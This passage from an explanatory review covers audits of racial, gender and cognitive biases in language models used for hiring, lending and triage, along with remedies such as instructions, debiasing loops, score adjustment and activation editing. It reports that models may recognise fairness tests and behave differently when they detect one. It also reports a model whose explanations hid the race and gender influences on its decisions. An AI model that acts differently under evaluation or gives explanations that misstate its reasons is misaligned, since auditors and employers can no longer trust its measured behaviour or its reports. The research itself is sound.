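In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most requests concerned 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency patients, each under the 40 names from Lukk's study. The models rated each profile, gave it a yes or no, and ranked profiles in lists of four, with ties allowed.

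The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 36 independent comparisons have an 84% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95³⁶). The researchers therefore applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after it.

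Black applicants' ratings were still 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the gap in the aid study. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in lending only a few times in a thousand. Under the correction, the strongest of the 36 results counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than about 1.4 times in a thousand (0.05/36). A small advantage for Black applicants may well be real, although it nearly vanished in an exploratory test where two of the models reasoned before answering.

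### How much a null result can prove

A study may find no difference either because there is none or because it collected too little data. Vohra and Ravikiran used three checks to tell these apart.

One is the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. It depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

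For hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023 points, so the study could detect a gap as small as about 0.064 points. The table compares these limits with the gaps Lukk found.

| Outcome | Smallest detectable gap | Gap in the aid study |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.090 points |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 points | 0.090 points |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 points | 0.090 points |
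| Hiring, ranking (first 150 lists) | 0.251 places | 0.067 places |
| Hiring, ranking (all 750 lists) | 0.074 places | 0.067 places |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 places | 0.067 places |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 places | 0.067 places |

The ratings were precise enough, but the first hiring rankings could easily have missed a gap three times the size of Lukk's. The researchers then added 600 lists.

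As a second check, they planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis would find them. It measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero. The largest demographic effect in the real rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, so this check shows only that the method works for effects much larger than those in dispute. Because it tests only the analysis, it can't show whether the models noticed the names.

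The strongest check is an equivalence bound, which states how large a gap could still exist. The researchers chose Lukk's gaps in advance as the sizes to rule out, then calculated:

bound = size of the estimated gap + 1.645 × standard error

For hiring rankings, this gives 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places, which is below 0.067. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points, just below 0.090. The data are therefore evidence against gaps as large as Lukk's in either direction, not merely a lack of evidence for them.

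The ranking result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra lists after seeing an inconclusive first estimate. More importantly, the bound is for Black applicants compared with White applicants, whereas the 0.067 in the aid study was the penalty for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the most precise result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* rules out a penalty that he hadn't reported. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between the two formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, which is wide enough to easily include a reversal as small as his.

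### What the null result leaves open

A ranking penalty as large as Lukk's could also exist in lending or triage, where the study could detect only much larger penalties. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models the original aid appeals, both of Lukk's effects reappeared in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. They suggest that something in the aid materials may produce the reversal, but they don't identify it.

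The ranking instructions also differed. Lukk's models had to rank the claimants, and a forced ranking of identical appeals may reflect little except their position in the list. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated his penalty for Asian claimants, it was larger in the disguised lists (0.075 places) than in those with identical appeals (0.050).

Names are also only one way to signal a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, added names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels to users' requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They measured how each cue changed three models' answers and how similar those changes were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Different lists of typically Black names had almost identical effects (0.99),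 but the effects of African American dialect matched those of the other cues for Black users at only about 0.49. Names usually produced almost no gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the cue. The study tested advice to users rather than judgments of applicants, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a test using names measures racial bias in general.

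The prompts in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also asked for only numbers and did not describe an employer, and realistic context can widen such gaps. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the study.

### Recognised tests and tied candidates

To test whether the models recognised the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the options included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for every list of identical applications under names of different races, but also for 74% of placebo lists, which compared no demographic groups. The multiple-choice question evidently suggested this answer, because when the models answered in their own words, they described only 5% of the placebo lists as fairness tests, compared with 89% of the identical lists and 2% of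 the disguised ones.

It is hard in general to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a question that detects recognition well in one model can detect it little better than chance in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering.

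Lukk thinks the models may split the money equally because they recognize the test, but he gives two other explanations. The prompts may resemble bias tests in the models' training, so that the models respond fairly without working out what the prompts are for. Or the models may correctly judge that a name is no reason to give someone more money. Lukk points out that the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different causes for the need. But many people would accept the cause as a reason to give more, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

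Vohra and Ravikiran had a better control, which was lists of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied the applications in every one of these lists, as they did in every list where identical applications had names of different races. The ties are therefore not specific to race and can be explained without a hidden preference. However, the models described the hobby lists as fairness tests just as often, so the experiment can't show whether they tied the applications because they recognised a test or because the applications were the same. Either way, a tie between identical applications doesn't show what the model would do with two different ones.

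Better evidence comes from experiments that vary how clearly the prompt signals a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a donation task for almost all of them. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that making prompts look more like a gender-bias test changed how models distributed their answers between the genders. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the behaviour in depth in just one model. So a high detection rate in an audit doesn't prove that detection lowered the measured bias.

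### When one group gets the weaker applications

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a bias that they had created themselves. They reran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions to see whether the wording mattered. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names had averaged 3.20 out of 5 and those with White names 3.15. Under one reworded version, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43, so the new wording seemed to have made the models biased against Black applicants.

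The apparent penalty for Black names came from how the names were assigned. Suppose a researcher goes through 12 applications repeatedly, adding White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names in turn. Because 12 is a multiple of 4, each application gets a name from the same group every time. Something similar happened here, and Black names were assigned more often to weak applications. Under the original instructions, the applications that received Black names in this smaller test had averaged 2.96, and those that received White names had averaged 3.39. That gap of 0.43 accounts for all of the apparent penalty. When the researchers gave every application the same number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

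### Is the order of candidates part of the test?

The title of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* refers partly to position bias. Being listed first improved rankings by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence shows only that order mattered about as much as the largest demographic effect.

A model that favours the first candidate in an audit may do the same for an employer who gives it a similar list, so it is misleading to count this effect as a fault of the audit. Order distorts a comparison of groups only if one group tends to appear earlier. The researchers had balanced the positions, but an employer who sorts applicants by surname does not. Similarly, a gap that appears in rankings but not in ratings is still a problem for a firm that ranks applicants. Format effects are a good reason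 to reject claims that a model is biased or fair in general, but not to ignore a result obtained in the format an employer uses.

### The same doubts about framing and anchoring

The results of cognitive bias tests also depend on the format of the test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold.

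If a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of a decision and when asked whether it opposes it, it may favour the word "no", favour whichever option comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these tendencies by varying the question, the order of the options and the answer labels in 1.35 million trials with ten models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from position. With neutral labels such as A and B, it had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

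This weakens many yes-or-no tests, but it weakens the BiasBuster result less. In that test, GPT-4 admitted twice as many students when asked whether to reject them as when asked whether to admit them. Both questions allowed only the answers "admit" and "reject", so a bias toward one of those words would have affected both. The change must have come from the question, although one pair of questions can't show how GPT-4 would respond to others.

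Huang's results also count against the view that models have no judgement independent of the format. When the models gave their decisions in free text, other models from two families classified those decisions, and the classifications agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings, typically at 0.87.

The result of an anchoring test can depend on what the model already knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B high and low anchors and measured how far its estimates followed them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The score was 0 for real facts and about 0.95 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. Neither result clearly shows good or bad judgement, because a model doesn't need the anchor if it knows the answer and has only the anchor to go on if it knows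 nothing. Bose did not test intermediate cases such as judging an applicant, where a CV gives some evidence but no answer.

A plainly irrelevant anchor avoids this problem. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the decision model Jev chose a sentence for a shoplifter after reading the total of two dice. The average sentence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12. With totals of 3 and 9, the difference was 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months among legal professionals in the original experiment. Even this smaller effect was an error, because a dice roll contains no information about the crime.

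Models gave lower grades after seeing an earlier failing score. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether this was only because texts already near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise. They found that grades further from the top also fell, by 0.23 points on average.

### Famous problems in the training text

Many tests of cognitive bias reuse published experiments, and *Machine Psychology* (2023) warned that models had probably seen those experiments in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found direct evidence of this problem in a related kind of test, well-known personality and values questionnaires. The 21 models it tested could recall items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a desired score.

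Such knowledge can make a model look more biased than it is. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B the disease problem as a routine task and found a gap of only 2 percentage points between the gain and loss wordings. When Bose told the model that this was a framing study, the gap rose to 62 points. In a new scenario with the same structure, the gap was 2 points when the model wasn't told this and 79 when it was. The model may have known what participants in framing studies usually do and acted accordingly, even in the new scenario, for which it can't have been repeating a memorised figure. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 means little.

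Knowledge of a famous problem can also hide an error. A person can't be more likely to have a certain job and be an activist than to have the job. Jev got the textbook problem testing this rule right in all 500 responses, but got an edited version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. This doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the original, and Jev solved three reworded puzzles of another kind every time. Testing one new version isn't enough either. When the researchers wrote 30 more versions of the job problem, Jev was always right on 11 and always wrong on nine, so a test using only one of them could have produced a perfect score or a score of zero.

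## How prompts and other remedies change the biases

An employer that finds a bias in its screening software can change the instructions, the text about the applicant, the way it collects answers, the final scores or the model itself. A few remedies reliably reduce one specific bias. Neutral wording nearly eliminated GPT-4's framing gap in BiasBuster, and averaging over every order cancels position bias. Others do little, such as Valkanova and Yordanov's detailed warning about decoys. A bias can also shrink because the model has become less accurate or has started to give everyone the same answer, so a test of a remedy also has to measure accuracy and how much the answers vary from person to person.

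### Telling a model to be rational

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 a set of 16 classic questions. Six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a sure gain, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence.

Newer and larger models answered more of the belief questions correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On the preference questions, their answers became more like people's and less consistent with expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. A better model may therefore estimate an applicant's chances more sensibly but still favour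 a safe candidate over a promising one.

Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. These gains are small, since the larger models often gave the human-like answer to a preference question more than half the time.

More detailed prompts worked no better. Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to three questions about gambles, but this did not reduce the bias. They also gave the models a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility, and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. With this prompt, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20.

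Bini and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded the models. Describing the human answer may instead make a model more likely to give it. This explanation fits Bose's experiment, in which gpt-oss-120B's framing gap grew after the model was told it was in a framing study.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the bias. *CogBias*, published in April 2026, tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. A debiasing instruction made the order of options matter less, improving the score for this bias by 40.5 points. It also raised accuracy by 5.9 points on ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say. But it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on questions about anchoring, sunk costs and similar errors of judgment. One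 possible reason is that a model can follow an instruction to ignore the order of options, but a warning about judgment doesn't give it a better estimate.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

Early studies found that a sentence in the prompt forbidding discrimination nearly removed racial and gender gaps in models' decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still works when the prompt is more like one an employer would write.

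Researchers used 111 real résumés of IT workers, varied the details that signalled race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results. The instructions ranged in length from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph text that warned against favouring any group, even with good intentions.

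With the bare prompts, four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) had racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any of the main tests was 12 points.

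Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted one possible cause, the passages praising diversity in Meta's text.

Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce it by adding a line about a competitive vacancy.

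Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. With a milder selection rule, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender. Given two résumés with the same military IT career, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable skills, and rejected Todd Baker, citing in part his lack of experience at a modern technology company.

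The share of candidates who pass may explain part of the contrast between the bare and realistic tests. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the bare test, but Mistral accepted only 40% in the realistic one. The same preference for a name changes the pass rate less when nearly everyone passes. For example, if a name multiplies a candidate's odds of an interview by 1.5, a pass rate of 95% rises by only 1.6 points, to 96.6% (the odds rise from 19 to 28.5), while a pass rate of 40% rises by 10 points, to 50% (the odds rise from 2/3 to 1).

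This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's gaps of 2 and 11 points correspond to odds ratios of about 1.2 and 1.6. The added details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as made it easier to see. The experiment also doesn't show whether the instructions reduced the gap in the realistic test, because every prompt contained one.

A later study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's first names. Five models scored the résumés from 1 to 10, and those with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models in Japanese to disregard the name and gender entirely.

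The instruction made no meaningful difference overall. GPT-4o's effect size, the average gap divided by how much the gap varied, fell only from 0.38 to 0.29. Llama 3.3 70B's effect size rose from 0.07 to 0.13 and became statistically significant.

### Removing the cue before the model reads it

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a program to replace each name with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the gender gap. This was almost guaranteed, because the versions differed only in the name and the program found every name. Real résumés contain other identity cues, such as those Tan and colleagues tested.

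The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the prompts that contained it, apparently by triggering the model's safety filter. If a firm's software recorded a refusal as a rejection, the placeholder would cause the rejection of applicants it was meant to protect.

A name is easy to find, but other influences may be harder to identify in advance. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, had the model look for them itself. Their method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, works in a loop:

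1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and marks any that could bias the answer.
2. It identifies the kind of bias.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove that bias, then checks the new version.
4. When it finds no more biased sentences, it answers the question.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers from finance, medicine and law. In the finance task, the model classified statements from US central bank meetings by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers added sentences to the prompts that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, for example by stating that most people chose it, or by threatening severe punishment if the model chose the right answer and that choice proved mistaken. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a prompt contained several such sentences. "One rewrite" is selfhelp, the method from BiasBuster.

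| Task and model | No remedy | One rewrite | Repeated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 45.6 | 84.8 |
| Finance, GPT-4o | 19.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Finance, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 89.8 |
| Finance, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Medicine, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.4 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 77.0 | 88.0 |

Repeated checking helped most when there were several things to remove. When a finance question contained only one planted sentence, GPT-4o did almost as well after a single rewrite as after repeated checking. Each round of checking also adds several requests to the model, which makes the process slower and more expensive.

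The planted hints always pointed to the wrong answer, so any method that deletes hints looks better in this test than it would if some hints were useful. In hiring, a sentence such as "the last two interviewers had doubts about her" may be useful evidence, and removing it could make the decision worse. A firm can decide beforehand which documents the model should see instead of leaving this choice to the model.

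### Asking for several answers

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second guess and averaging the two. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested a similar method on models including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model gave five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and a program calculated the weighted average.

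In one example, GPT-6.1 estimated the probability that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave five estimates with weights: 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10). Their weighted average is 1.925%. When asked for a single number, it gave 2%.

There is a statistical reason not to expect much from this method. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, their simple average has a variance of

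σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Averaging five independent estimates would cut the variance by 80%. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, which is plausible when a model writes them one after another in the same answer, averaging cuts the variance by only 16%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share, such as the pull of an anchor.

Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, some of the biases themselves and some of the remedy, which was to ask the model for five estimates. Eleven tests confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for it to matter, and it was harmful. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and asked how likely it was, asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 percentage points further from 100%. The same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer about 4 points closer to 100%.

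The method's effect on anchoring also differed between models. Jhang measured how closely estimates followed a random number, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These comparisons were not among the 45 planned tests.

In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, while using the weights in the average changed those measures by less than 0.1. So the request itself changed the estimates, and a better averaging formula would not have helped.

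An employer can also reword the question several times and take the most common answer. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) tested this in *Prompt Fairness* because rewording can affect groups unequally. They had Llama 2 13B rephrase questions about people in the Adult census data as if a White or Black man or woman were asking. A small reasoning model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted each person's income. In the table, sensitivity measures how much the model's answers varied between phrasings in the same style.

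| Style of the question | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

The writing style was that of the person asking, not the person whose income the model predicted. If the same happened in hiring, a manager's writing style could change an applicant's result. But Llama imitated the styles, and its imitations may be stereotyped, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat questions written by real Black women.

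Taking the majority answer reduced the largest divergence between two styles' answers from 0.16 to about 0.09. This makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If five rewordings each have an independent 60% chance of producing the right answer, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps when errors occur under only a few wordings, and makes errors more likely when they persist across most wordings.

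### Fair instructions and examples for income prediction

Census records include people's actual incomes, so researchers can check how a fairness remedy affects the accuracy of income predictions. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tested several remedies on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset and 1,000 New Yorkers from ACSIncome. They measured fairness with a parity ratio, which takes the share of men and the share of women predicted to have high incomes and divides the smaller share by the larger. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal.

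The researchers first tried short instructions, such as to ignore sex completely or to predict high incomes for women and men at the same rate. No instruction worked consistently across models. They then automated the search by having a model write a one-sentence instruction, receive the resulting accuracy and parity ratio, and try again, for 100 rounds.

Another remedy was to add solved examples to the prompt. For each person, a program chose similar people of the same sex as examples and used the model's own earlier predictions about them as the answers. The researchers then varied the share of high earners among the examples, separately for women and men. With enough high earners in the women's examples, the model predicted high incomes for women more often than for men.

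One remedy tried on larger models was self-revision. The model predicted incomes for 40 people at a time, compared its predictions for men and women, and changed some borderline answers if the shares differed by more than 15 percentage points.

| Model and remedy | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity ratio | ACSIncome: accuracy | ACSIncome: parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 83% | 0.36 | 76% | 0.86 |
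| Mistral 7B, best instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 71% | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 76% | 0.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, none | 79% | 0.51 | 71% | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, best instruction | 78% | 0.95 | 72% | 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, chosen examples | 76% | 0.91 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet, none | 79% | 0.50 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-revision | 73% | 0.98 | 75% | 0.90 |

Most of the remedies brought the parity ratio close to 1, several with little loss of accuracy. The best instructions would probably perform worse in practice, because the researchers chose them partly by their parity ratios on the same 1,000 people. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

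In Adult, the real share of high earners among women is only about 0.4 times the share among men, so a ratio near 1 isn't a sign of accurate prediction. Mistral's original ratio of 0.36 was already close to the real one. Claude's self-revision made the predicted shares almost equal, but it also made about 60 more of the 1,000 predictions wrong. That trade-off may be reasonable if the predictions decide who gets an opportunity, but it makes little sense if the aim is to estimate incomes.

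Self-revision also breaks the norm that the same case should get the same answer. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that two similar people may receive different predictions. A person's result can also depend on who else is in their group of 40, because the model compares the sexes within each group.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

An employer can change how it turns a model's scores into decisions without changing the model or its prompt. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method of doing this for closed models, which outsiders can use but not modify. They tested it on GPT-4o and three open models, with tasks that included predicting incomes in the Adult and ACSIncome datasets.

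The method first asks the model how likely the outcome is, and then which group the person probably belongs to. It asks the second question because the researchers removed sex and race from the profiles. A small program then corrects both sets of probabilities using data on people whose income and group are known, and learns a decision rule that keeps the gap between groups below a chosen limit while losing as little accuracy as possible.

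A simplified example shows how such a rule works. Let r be the probability of a high income and w the probability that the person is a woman. The rule predicts a high income if the adjusted score is above 0.5:

adjusted score = r + 0.1 × (2w − 1)

| Person | r | w | Adjusted score | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.47 | high | low |
| B | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.64 | high | high |
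| C | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.53 | low | high |
| D | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.36 | low | low |

The values of w add up to 2, so two of the four people are expected to be women. Before the adjustment, A and B have high predictions. Together they count as 0.3 women and 1.7 men, so 15% of the women and 85% of the men have high predictions. After the adjustment, B and C have high predictions, and the shares are 55% of the women and 45% of the men. The gap falls from 70 percentage points to 10, and women now have the higher rate. If the original probabilities are right, expected accuracy falls from 62.5% to 57.5%.

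Across the tests, Xian and colleagues' method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than a simple baseline without a fairness method. On the Adult dataset, with fewer than 1,000 labelled people, it also did better than a program trained directly on the census details. This advantage disappeared with more data, because a few probabilities from the language model contain less information than the full profile.

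For an employer, the main obstacle is getting labelled data, since few firms know how rejected applicants would have performed. The method also doesn't make the decision blind to sex. Person A loses a favourable prediction because their profile resembles a man's, even though it doesn't state their sex.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

After instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed what happened inside the models. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers contain information about the text, including clues to a person's race and gender. The edit removes part of that information in four steps:

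1. The researchers run the model on short, artificial decision problems about people from two groups, such as Black and White people. They average the activations for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other and divide each number by how much it usually varies, so that large numbers don't dominate. They then rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
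3. They find where each group's average lies along this direction and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real application, they move each activation v to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which typically varied by the same amount, and the group averages were (5, 3) and (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), with length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 5.8 and 0.8 along u, and their midpoint is 3.3. An applicant at (6, 2) lies at 6.0 along u, so the edit subtracts 2.7 × (0.8, 0.6). The result is (3.84, 0.38), which lies at 3.3. Every other applicant also ends up at 3.3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

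The researchers made this edit for both race and gender, in every layer and at every token. In the four open models, it kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually below 1.

The edit also reduced bias when résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to each anonymous résumé, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but the edit, which was based on artificial problems about race, greatly reduced this gap. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

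The edit's side effects varied between models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. In the realistic test, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can explain only part of this rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Raising one of two equally large groups to the other's rate raises the average by half the gap, so closing even a 12-point gap would add only 6 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset its selection rule.

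*CogBias* used a related edit, called steering, to reduce cognitive biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Steering compares a model's activations under instructions that encourage a bias with those under instructions that discourage it, then subtracts a multiple of the difference from the activations as the model runs. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of ability, but Qwen lost 19.0 points when the edit targeted errors of judgment.

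These results are less convincing because the learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more than random edits did, and a direction learned for one kind of bias worked about as well on another. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general. That is a less likely explanation for Karvonen and Marks's results, because Mistral and Gemma-2 kept almost all of their exam performance while their gaps nearly vanished.

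Only someone with access to a model's internals can make either edit, so a firm that uses GPT or Claude has to rely on the developer to make it. A firm that runs open models needs a new edit for each one, since the directions in *CogBias* did not transfer between models.

### Matching the remedy to the bias

The choice of remedy depends largely on whether the employer can identify the source of the bias and separate it from useful information.

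| Source of the bias | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | One neutral question for everyone | Another phrase may still have an effect |
| Earlier score or opinion | Withhold it until the model has judged the application | Loss of real evidence |
| Order of candidates | Average over several orders | More runs, and weaker preferences |
| A clearly worse candidate in the list | Judge each applicant separately | Less accurate comparisons |
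| Name | Remove it | Other details reveal the group, or the model refuses |
| Identity cues throughout the text | Edit the model's activations | Needs access to the model, and may change how many pass |
| Scores that are too high or too low | Correct them using known outcomes | Past hires may differ from new applicants |

Instructions are not the first choice for correcting any of these biases, because their effects vary so much between models and prompts. They are still worth trying for a bias such as choosing the first option, as long as the employer tests them in the full prompt it will use.

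Correcting one bias can create another because the norms of fairness conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are high earners, and a rule must predict a high income for 30 of each. Even if every income is known, the rule will miss 10 of the 40 high-earning men and wrongly include 10 of the 80 low-earning women. Similarly, choosing the examples for Mistral 7B on ACSIncome raised the parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 without lowering accuracy, but it reduced a second ratio, which equals 1 when the sexes have the same error rates, from 0.89 to 0.59.

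A correction can also overshoot when the original bias is smaller than expected or favors the other group. In one of their prompts, Cherepanova and colleagues told the model to predict high incomes for women slightly more often than for men. This might help a model that underestimates women's incomes, but in a hiring prompt it would probably increase the advantage for women found by Rozado and by Hoffstedde and colleagues. Some researchers suspect that developers created this advantage by overcorrecting when they trained models not to discriminate against women. Wang and colleagues found that further training enlarged the advantage, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

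## What happens when people and employers act on the output

No remedy removes every bias, so an employer has to decide whether a screening model is still better than the alternative, which is usually a busy recruiter. The case for using one has four premises:

1. Human recruiters are biased.
2. A model is more consistent than they are.
3. Employers can measure a model's errors and correct them.
4. A person checks the model's recommendation before acting on it.

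If all four premises hold, a model and a human reviewer together should treat applicants better than recruiters alone. The first has strong support, but the others depend on conditions that employers often don't meet.

### How many employers use AI to screen

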